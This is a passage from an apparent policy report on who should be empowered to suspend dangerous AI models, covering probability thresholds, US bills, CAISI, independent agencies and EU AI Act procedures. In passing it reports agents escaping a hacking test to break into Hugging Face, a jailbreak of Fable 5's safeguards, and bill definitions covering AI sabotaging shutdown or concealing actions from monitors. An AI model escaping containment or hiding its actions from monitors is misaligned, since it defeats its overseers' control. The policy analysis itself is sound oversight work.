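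The companies' involvement in drafting seems acceptable, since their engineers know a lot about jailbreaks and the four criteria are sensible. Letting them also score jailbreaks of their own models, or decide which score is high enough for an emergency order, would be a mistake. A government laboratory could do the scoring, and the law could set the required score.

### How likely the danger has to be

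The formula for false and missed alarms can help with setting that level. With *B* for the harm that a rightful stop avoids, after subtracting what users lose, and *C* for the cost of a wrongful stop, officials should act when the probability of danger, *p*, meets this condition:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The cost of a wrongful stop grows each day the order lasts. In an invented example, a rightful stop avoids $20 billion in harm and a wrongful one costs users $0.5 billion a week. The table gives the threshold for three lengths of order, assuming the model has to stay off for the whole period to prevent the harm, perhaps because the patch takes that long.

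| Length of the order | Cost if the model was safe | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $0.5 billion | 2.4% |
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | $1.3 billion | 6% |
| 90 days | $6.4 billion | 24% |

Suppose officials estimate a 1 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous jailbreak, and a test then comes back positive. The test detects 80 per cent of dangerous jailbreaks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 such cases, ten would be dangerous, and the test would flag eight of them. It would also flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Eight of the 107 positive results would be correct, so the probability of danger after one positive result is about 7.5 per cent.

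That is enough for an order of one week or 18 days, but far too little for 90 days. If a second, independent test of the same quality is also positive, the probability rises to about 39 per cent, enough to justify the longest order in the table. A negative result would lower it to about 1.8 per cent, and officials should then lift even a one-week order. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short order but not a long one, and officials should use the short order to gather better evidence.

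This conclusion depends partly on when the harm would happen. If a patch will take 90 days and the $20 billion in harm would be spread evenly over that time, a one-week order would avoid only about a thirteenth of it. The threshold for that order would then be the same 24 per cent as for the long order, apart from the value of the extra time for testing. A short order on weak evidence makes most sense when a fix or a decisive test is days away, or when the first days are the most dangerous because hospitals haven't had time to protect themselves.

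### When the numbers are guesses

In a real case, an estimate of *B* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Officials can instead calculate how large *B* would have to be to justify an order. At 7.5 per cent, a one-week order in the example is worthwhile if a rightful stop would avoid more than about $6.2 billion in harm. Experts who can't estimate the damage may still be able to say whether it would probably exceed that amount.

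A very large *B* causes the opposite problem. If someone argues that a model could do $20 trillion in damage, the threshold for switching it off for a week falls to 0.0025 per cent, and almost any rumour would be enough. Even the original example's 1 per cent starting probability, taken literally, would justify switching the model off for two days without any report. However large the possible harm, a law should therefore require some minimum evidence specific to the model, such as a reproduced result. Otherwise an official could always justify an order by describing a frightening enough scenario.

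The starting probability matters just as much. If it is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, two positive tests raise it to only 6 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, a single positive test raises it to 30 per cent. Officials could improve their estimate of this probability by recording how many credible reports turn out to be serious. They could measure their laboratories' accuracy by sending them an unlabelled mixture of harmless and dangerous jailbreaks. Researchers once checked WHO's four questions in a similar way, by sending invented outbreaks to national health offices.

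Two tests may also share a flaw. For example, two laboratories might use the same automated grader, which sometimes mistakes confident nonsense for a working attack. If half of the first laboratory's false alarms come from a flaw that would also fool the second, two positive results raise the probability to only about 10.5 per cent, rather than 39. If the second laboratory would repeat every mistake, its result adds nothing. The second test should therefore use a different method. If several companies telephone officials about the same report, they should count as one source.

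### Matching the measure to the evidence

The next table extends the invented example from suspension alone to four measures, each lasting a week. The last column gives the probability above which each measure is better than the milder one in the previous row. For monitoring, the comparison is with doing nothing.

| Measure | Harm avoided if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is safe | Best choice above |
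|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of users' requests | $4 billion | $5 million | 0.1% |
| A quick patch that also blocks some harmless requests | $12 billion | $20 million | 0.2% |
| Access only for vetted users | $18 billion | $300 million | 4.5% |
| Suspension for everyone | $20 billion | $500 million | 9.1% |

Suspending a system is better than doing nothing if the probability that it is hazardous is above 2.4 per cent. Suspension avoids just $2 billion more in harm than limiting access to vetted users, so it is better than limited access only when the probability is above 9.1 per cent. Limited access is therefore the best choice after one positive test, which puts the probability at 7.5 per cent, and suspension is the best choice after two independent positive tests. An official who compares suspension only with inaction will shut down models too readily, which is a good reason for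 a law to require officials to explain why each milder measure would not be enough.

The kind of danger matters as well as its probability. Limiting access to vetted users works against criminals, but it does little if the model itself is the problem, since a trustworthy hospital can't prevent an agent from breaking into other systems on its own. After a loss of control, it makes more sense to take away the model's internet access, passwords and ability to act without approval. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. A hospital might safely keep using such a model to summarize documents while being forbidden to use it as an agent.

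At a hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions, *C* might include patients harmed by staff mistakes that the model would have caught. One option is to let the hospital keep using the model under closer monitoring. Another is to make the developer send the hospital's requests to an older model. Anthropic already does something similar when Fable 5's safeguards block an individual request, sending it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If such a substitute reduced the cost of a wrongful stop in the example from $500 million to $100 million a week, the threshold for choosing suspension over doing nothing would fall from 2.4 to 0.5 per cent. The hospital would need to test the substitute in advance, since an unfamiliar model could make its own mistakes.

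An order against an open-weight model doesn't stop criminals from using their own copies. If 90 per cent of the harm would continue, *B* falls from $20 billion to $2 billion. The cost to law-abiding users stays the same, so the threshold for a one-week order rises from 2.4 to 20 per cent. Officials would usually do better to warn likely victims instead.

Evidence of a safeguard bypass also matters less for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can modify or remove the safeguards. Officials should mainly consider what such a model can do without them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

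## Which national institution should hold the power

Eight candidates to hold the legal authority to declare an AI system an emergency hazard come up in the American debate, including the system's developer. The ratings in the table are rough because nobody has yet used an emergency power written for AI.

| Candidate | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
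| Developer | Minutes | Best on its own model | None | Its own, rarely the government's | Shareholders, later lawsuits |
| President | Hours | Little | Weak | Full | Voters |
| Security department | Hours | Good on hacking | Weak | Good | Congress and courts |
| Trade department | Hours | Good, through CAISI | Weak, and it promotes industry | Partial | Congress and courts |
| CAISI | Days | Good, but few staff | Weak today | Depends on companies' consent | Through the commerce secretary |
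| Independent agency | Days | Could be good | Fairly strong | Needs cleared staff | Written findings, Congress and courts |
| State governor | Hours | Little | Strong towards Washington | Little | State voters |
| Court | Days to weeks | Little | Strongest | Case by case | Published reasons and appeals |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than any official can order it to, but it bears most of the cost of a false alarm and only part of the harm if it fails to act on a real hazard. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $4 billion in harm over the next week, an expected harm of $200 million. Withdrawing it would cost the developer $50 million. If courts would later make the developer pay for a tenth of the harm, it would expect to pay only $20 million for leaving the model on, which is less than the cost of withdrawing it. Developers should still have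 to act first when they find a problem, but somebody else needs the power to overrule them.

The president, who approved the June 2026 decision to cut off Anthropic's models, has access to all classified information and can quickly settle disputes between departments. But a president may also be tempted to use the power for political gain. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. With public opinion like that, a dramatic shutdown might benefit a president whether or not the evidence was good. Giving the power to a cabinet secretary only partly solves this, because the president can dismiss the secretary, but it does establish which department's staff prepare the evidence and who has to sign the order.

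### Homeland Security and the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

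CISA is a reasonable choice for hacking emergencies, since it already helps hospitals and power companies defend their networks. The intelligence director could supply secret evidence. CISA could help less with biological weapons or with how models behave. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, the government's main tester of frontier models, so CAISI would take part only if the commerce secretary brought it in.

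The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department acted, and it had earned nothing in 2025. The bill also doesn't clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights for download. The department could fix both problems, because it would have to update the definitions by rule every year.

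Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
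- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the item about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deleted a log file to hide a mistake from a monitor would arguably qualify under the third item. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that the measures be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

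The secretary could order the company to stop running the system, cut off every user, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, or shut the system down. When the department writes its rules on what companies must be able to do, it must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders, when a hospital would most need the protection.

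A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks by audit or inspection and sends Congress a report. The bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the secretary to give the public reasons.

The company has 48 hours, including weekends, to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but the secretary doesn't have to show it the determination behind the order. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Its customers get a notice but have no right to petition.

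An order under the bill lasts until the secretary lifts it or a court overturns it, so a secretary who lost interest in the case would leave the model off indefinitely. The lack of an expiry date is the bill's worst flaw and one of the easiest to fix.

Ordinary violations carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order carries one of up to $20 million. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to order the company to comply, which is probably the more serious threat.

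### Two emergencies the bill might miss

Amazon's report on Fable 5 doesn't appear to describe a covered incident. The researchers got around the safeguards, but nobody died, and the model didn't resist a shutdown or hide anything. The bill's examples of lost control all involve the system itself breaking its restrictions, and here a person broke them, though a government lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer never intended. Researchers who try a jailbreak under controlled conditions are probably also doing "structured testing".

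The secretary would therefore have no emergency power over a jailbreak that researchers found before criminals used it, even though that is the best time to act. The bill leaves other legal powers unchanged, so officials could still use export controls in that situation.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that Lieu presented the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the agents reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that the whole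 episode happened during a structured test, while the government could argue that an attack on another company's servers was outside it, and both readings seem plausible.

Another problem is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the model most responsible for the break-in, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably hadn't heard of the break-in when they wrote the exclusion for testing. They could now limit that exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, and extend the bill to systems that companies use only internally.

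In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will be chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, which should help the bill.

### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

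A rival bill introduced the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give the emergency power to the commerce secretary. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with two more sponsors from each party, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
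|---|---|---|
| Who must be consulted | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence | A new under secretary for AI security |
| Which models | Costly ones that a large company sells as a service | Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including for internal use |
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
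| Length of the first order | No limit | 45 days at most |
| Later orders | None needed | 90 days, renewable on new findings |
| Hearing | None; written petition within 48 hours | On request within 10 days; decision within 30 more |
| Largest daily fine | $20 million | $10 million, plus prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. Because the definition covers foreseeable risks, the secretary can act before anyone is hurt. "Imminent" means only "present or impending", which leaves much room to argue about timing.

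This test fits the Hugging Face case better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It covers a developer's internal use of a model, and the definition of catastrophic risk has no general exclusion for testing. Officials would still have needed grounds to expect damage on the scale of $1 billion.

Officials would have had trouble applying the definition to the Amazon report. A model's help with a cyberweapon counts only if that help "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have cited the eight other models that produced the same demonstration. But a separate exclusion for already public information applies only if people can get the information from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. That suggests rival chatbots don't count as public sources. The central factual dispute of June could have become an argument about how the definition was worded.

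The bill has much better safeguards than the AI Kill Switch Act. Each order must describe the dangerous practice, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would remove the risk. The secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or channels instead of the whole model. At a hearing, the secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days.

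Three weaknesses remain:

- The first order can last a long time without outside review. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review it until the secretary issues a final order, and the hearing officer can be someone the secretary picks. The whole 18-day shutdown of June 2026 could have come and gone before a judge looked at the evidence.
- The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published methods for making one. A secretary who never published any methods would never have to write an assessment.
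- The public sees final orders, with redactions, but the bill doesn't require publication of the first, provisional one.

The FRONTIER Act would also give federal officials, including the president, their only legal way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any attempt to do so another way. This limit answers a complaint by LawAI, a legal research institute, that officials are using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving companies no due process. But whether the limit applies depends on the reason officials give. If the commerce secretary cited Chinese espionage, the government could argue that export law still applied. Lutnick's June 2026 letter did cite foreign military intelligence.

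Commerce is also an awkward choice because part of its job is to help American companies sell abroad, so it may hesitate to stop a leading export. The new under secretary wouldn't add much independence, because the secretary appoints that official and can ignore the advice. The bill does create one outside source of warnings by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. But the developer would be paying the organization, and might prefer one that seldom found such risks.

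The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in September for a committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan made a similar appeal on 1 September and called current federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). She published a revised summary on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

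Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### Letting CAISI make the finding

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) proposes dividing the work. CAISI would review a suspect model, and BIS, the export control office, could enforce a restriction only if CAISI had made a written finding. CISA would provide information about threats. The executive branch would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

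The proposal gives the testers a veto, which would have mattered in June 2026 if Anthropic was right that CAISI thought the company's safeguards were strong. But CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. Rasser notes that the commerce secretary can remove CAISI's leaders at will, so a secretary who disliked a finding could replace the person who had to sign it. When the Atlantic Council wrote its proposal, CAISI had no confirmed director.

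CAISI's size is a more immediate problem. In July 2026 it had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. It had still completed more than 40 evaluations and signed agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. Thirty people could probably check one urgent jailbreak, but if three arrived in the same week, they would have to drop their other work.

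An overstretched office with a veto could also block a necessary order simply because nobody had time to test the model. A law could let the secretary act alone for a few days if CAISI missed a deadline to answer, but not if CAISI had tested the model and found no serious danger.

Another objection is that companies will stop confiding in CAISI once its findings can shut down their products. The Atlantic Council raises this itself and says the thresholds for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. American aviation offers some support for separating investigators from enforcers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't ground an aircraft, which is the FAA's job. The separation would be less complete for AI, because under this plan a CAISI finding would lead straight to an order.

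Compulsory testing would reduce the problem, since a company couldn't keep its model away from CAISI by staying silent. CAISI would still lose some informal help, such as calls from engineers about odd results. A legal promise of narrower orders for companies that report promptly might restore some of that help.

The Atlantic Council also wanted the government to publish by 1 August its criteria for restricting a model, as part of a voluntary testing framework. The White House has kept that framework secret, so the criteria are still unpublished.

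### An independent agency

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organization, would build a new agency around CAISI with an emergency power. If a credible and acute threat appeared, the agency would carry out a 72-hour review and could then impose a temporary order. It would need independent validation of the danger and a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

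Most cases would call for less than an emergency order. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, closer logging and narrower access for a moderate danger, and temporary restrictions when people can get around the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability. Only an acute national security threat would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results it already had. Those results would come from a 30-day review before each release, which Rasser wants to make mandatory. The executive order of June 2026 expressly avoided requiring such a review. Without one, the agency would have to rely on whatever tests companies had agreed to.

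A 72-hour review is too slow for some emergencies, because the model would stay online until the review ended. A cabinet secretary could instead immediately order the model offline for three days, and the order would lapse unless the agency extended it. In the earlier invented example, where a wrongful stop costs users $0.5 billion a week, a three-day false alarm would cost about $0.2 billion. This seems better than giving either body all the power, because the secretary could act quickly but couldn't keep a model offline for long without persuading people who don't work for the department.

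Critics of independent agencies worry about regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gradually gain control of the regulator. Rasser's answer is that June 2026 already looked like capture, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown without independent validation or a public record. That is a fair description of the procedure, though Amazon was also one of Anthropic's main investors. The agency would have several protections:

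- fixed, staggered terms for its leaders;
- findings that it must publish in unclassified form;
- rules on conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before staff can take jobs in the industry;
- several competing outside evaluators;
- money from Congress instead of industry fees;
- outside audits, and an expiry date for the agency unless Congress renews it.

Some of these protections have drawbacks. People who can test frontier models can earn very high salaries at the companies that build them, so a long waiting period might deter the best candidates. Rasser would partly offset this by exempting the agency from ordinary government pay scales. Relying on Congress for money keeps companies from buying influence, but Congress has given CAISI very little so far.

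Fixed terms may also offer less protection than they seem to. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. If a president could also dismiss the AI agency's leaders, publishing its findings would offer stronger protection, because a new director could not easily suppress test results that were already public.

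### Making the government go to court

In June, the month of the shutdown, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with several options for blocking unsafe models. A government agency would review developers' safety reports and the work of independent evaluators. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

In one version, the agency would have to sue the company to obtain these remedies, except when a catastrophe was imminent. It could then impose a provisional measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A judge has no stake in the AI industry and doesn't work for the president. Judges know little about jailbreaks and would depend on the two sides' experts, but they often decide technical disputes that way. Court review seems a good check on a provisional order, but a lawsuit would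 often be too slow to be the only way to stop a model.

Another option in the framework would let the agency intervene only if a developer had skipped a required report, the outside evaluation was inadequate, or either the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, which would prevent an official from inventing a danger to punish a company. But Fable 5 had already been tested when Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak. Unless an evaluator reopened its work, the agency would have had to wait, even if the jailbreak was as bad as the government feared. Anthropic has an interest in how much discretion its regulator gets, although it presents these as options for legislators to combine and suggests they could start with a lighter version.

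In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The legislation would let the government block risky training and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

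These proposals mostly concern how companies develop new models, so they don't settle who should stop one that people already use. The embedded evaluators could help with that decision. With access like an employee's, they might have noticed the agents' messages in the Hugging Face case weeks before the break-in. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. A law would need to specify whom they should call and protect them if the company objected.

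### State governors and data centres

California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 call for a state shutdown power but don't create one. California could use such a power more effectively than most states because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters there, and an order against one of them could affect users everywhere.

A governor could act when the federal government was unwilling to, perhaps because the president was close to the company. But a governor has little access to federal intelligence, and California depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. Letting a second government declare emergencies would also cause more false alarms. If the error rates are those of the 737 MAX example and the two governments judge independently, adding California would cut missed alarms from 10 to 1 per cent of dangerous cases but raise false alarms from 20 to 36 per cent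 of harmless ones. If a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, adding California would reduce total harm only when more than about one in six reports involve a real danger.

The FRONTIER Act might not stop California from taking this power. As introduced, it bars new state obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The list of barred obligations doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, and the clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials. A court might still find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme. The Act more clearly threatens California's separate recommendation for independent testing, unless Congress adopts Trahan's November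 revision, which would keep state laws that give more protection than the federal one.

A sensible compromise would let a governor order state agencies to remove a model from their systems immediately and demand a federal answer within a day or two. That would put pressure on the federal government without letting one state decide for everyone.

A proposed amendment in Britain concerns the power to shut down data centres. A country whose hospitals use American models may have no authority over the developer, but it can give orders to data centres on its own soil. The power would be useful against a system running on British machines without its owner's control. It would be poorly suited to a popular hosted model, because the developer could send British users' requests to computers abroad, while the data centre's other customers lost service. British officials would probably do better with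 a power to order companies to stop offering a named model in Britain, keeping data centre shutdown as a last resort.

### Political misuse and equal treatment

Whoever holds the power could use it against a company the government dislikes, or spare one the government likes. Frequent false alarms would attract criticism, but favouritism is harder to see because the public doesn't hear about orders that officials decided not to issue.

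Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, and that no developer gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its model's risks. Neither House bill contains such an equal-treatment rule for emergency orders. This rule would have been relevant in June 2026, when Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

Officials could apply the rule by trying the same jailbreak on rival models. If five rivals gave equally dangerous answers, the government would have to restrict all six or explain why one was different. Testing the rivals might take days, so the law should require the comparison before officials extend the order, not before they issue it. Companies whose models hadn't caused any trouble would dislike being tested, but their customers would benefit from learning whether those models had the same weakness.

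Written findings help for a similar reason. If an official must state what the jailbreak did, who reproduced it and why a milder measure wouldn't work, there is a record to compare with the next case. That record would be more convincing if CAISI's technical assessment were published with the order and the secretary's office could edit it only to remove dangerous details.

These laws would make abuse of the power slower and easier to prove in court, but they wouldn't stop a determined president. The government would still have power over AI companies without them, since officials managed to take two models offline in June when none of these laws were in place.

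### The shutdown switch as a target

Criminals and hostile states would like to control any mechanism that lets a company switch off its model for everyone. An attacker who could trigger the shutdown might disable a model that thousands of hospitals and network defenders relied on, perhaps just before attacking their networks.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would send a shutdown order and the company would carry it out. This avoids the most dangerous design, in which an official has a button connected to every model. Most companies that host models can already turn them off, so the new risk comes mainly from the legal duty to obey quickly. An attacker who could forge a convincing order might be able to cause a shutdown without breaking into any system. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down but has no specific provisions for protecting it, and the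 department's standards for shutdowns would be voluntary.

Banks guard against forged payment instructions by calling back on a known number and having a second person approve them. The same precautions would add only minutes to an emergency order. Companies could also practise shutting down part of a service, which would show whether the backup systems worked.

An attacker could also stage an emergency. A hostile government that wanted an American model offline might publish a frightening jailbreak, or use the model in a small attack and leave obvious traces. This tactic becomes more attractive if officials shut models down readily. Officials could make it less rewarding by keeping vetted hospitals and defenders connected whenever the danger comes from misuse, since the attacker would most want to cut off those users.

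## Declarations by the European Union and international bodies

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law written for AI, the AI Act, that lets officials take a dangerous system off the market. Because it applies in 27 countries, it is the closest thing so far to an international power to stop an AI system. The Act has one procedure for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models that many of those products run on.

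### How one country's ban can spread

Each member state has a market surveillance authority, an agency that checks whether products on sale follow EU rules. The European Commission's *Article 79* and the European Commission's *Article 81* give the procedure for an AI system that seems to threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the AI Act.
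2. If it doesn't, the authority tells the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't be longer than 15 working days.
3. If the company does too little, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country. It sends the Commission and the other member states its evidence and the company's arguments.
4. The others have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too.
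5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the country and the company and decides within six months of being notified. Either every member state must then restrict the system, or the first country must lift its ban.

The last two periods shorten to 30 and 60 days for practices the Act bans outright, such as selling a tool intended to make sexual images of people without their consent.

This is a reasonable way to turn one country's suspicion into a common decision. Twenty-seven authorities acting alone would raise even more false alarms than the three regulators in the 737 MAX example. But the process is slow, so a mistaken ban can last six months in one country, and a justified one can take as long to reach the other 26.

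Authorities can make little use of the Article 79 procedure for now. They can act under it only after finding that a system breaks the Act, and in July 2026 legislators postponed most of the rules that a dangerous system would break. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until those requirements apply, authorities will mostly have to rely on the Act's bans and transparency rules.

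The same amendments moved supervision of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for some systems since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 75* shows that these include most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. National authorities still supervise products that one company builds on another company's model, and a few other categories, including systems for critical infrastructure and some that police forces and banks provide.

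A national authority worried about ChatGPT can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That would be too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using against hospitals, though it may be fine for a biased recruitment tool.

The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, demand access to a system and order the company to keep its records, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Under *Article 75c*, it must show a company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. The amendments also let it use the general powers of product safety authorities, which include ordering an immediate withdrawal, so it may be able to act faster in an emergency. It isn't entirely clear how these two sets of rules interact.

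The Office can fine a company that ignores an order and add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income. A developer that earns $20 billion a year could pay up to about $2.7 million a day, compared with up to $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act.

### When the danger comes from the model

The Commission has sole charge of general-purpose models and can act against one on its own initiative. It is also advised by a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or thinks the model is capable enough to count as one with systemic risk, a category with stricter rules. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give the facts and reasons behind an alert. The Commission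 doesn't have to investigate, but it must tell a board of member states before it uses its powers to do so.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Commission can use in turn. It can demand documents from the developer. It can test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. And it can request measures, up to restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, so the penalty is more serious for a developer that keeps a model online over a weekend than for one that keeps it online all year.

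The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The next item, on restriction, withdrawal and recall, is subject only to the general requirement that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text lets officials withdraw a model on less evidence than they need to demand a patch. A court would probably reject that reading, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the text gives officials little guidance on how much evidence they need in an emergency.

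Neither article sets the Commission a deadline or provides an emergency procedure. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure, but it doesn't have to, so it could in principle act within a day. It can also make the developer's promises binding instead of taking further action.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance dialogues its first tool of choice, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases. According to Christoph, when the Commission used similar powers over large online platforms, it opened a formal case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has few people who can test frontier models. A report that Christoph cites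 recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, after both the June order against Anthropic and the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither event tested them. They would have been of limited use in July anyway, because officials can't withdraw a model that was never on the market, and OpenAI never sold the model most responsible for the break-in.

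The panel can raise an alert without waiting for an official to ask, which is an advantage over WHO's Emergency Committees, which meet only when the Director-General convenes them. But an alert needs a majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. In the Friday case, 31 experts would have to agree over a weekend. Article 90 also doesn't require anyone to publish the alert, so the Commission could ignore it without the public knowing. A small group of members on call could issue a provisional alert for the full panel to confirm within a week. The Commission could then be required to publish its response once any jailbreak was fixed.

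### China's emergency system

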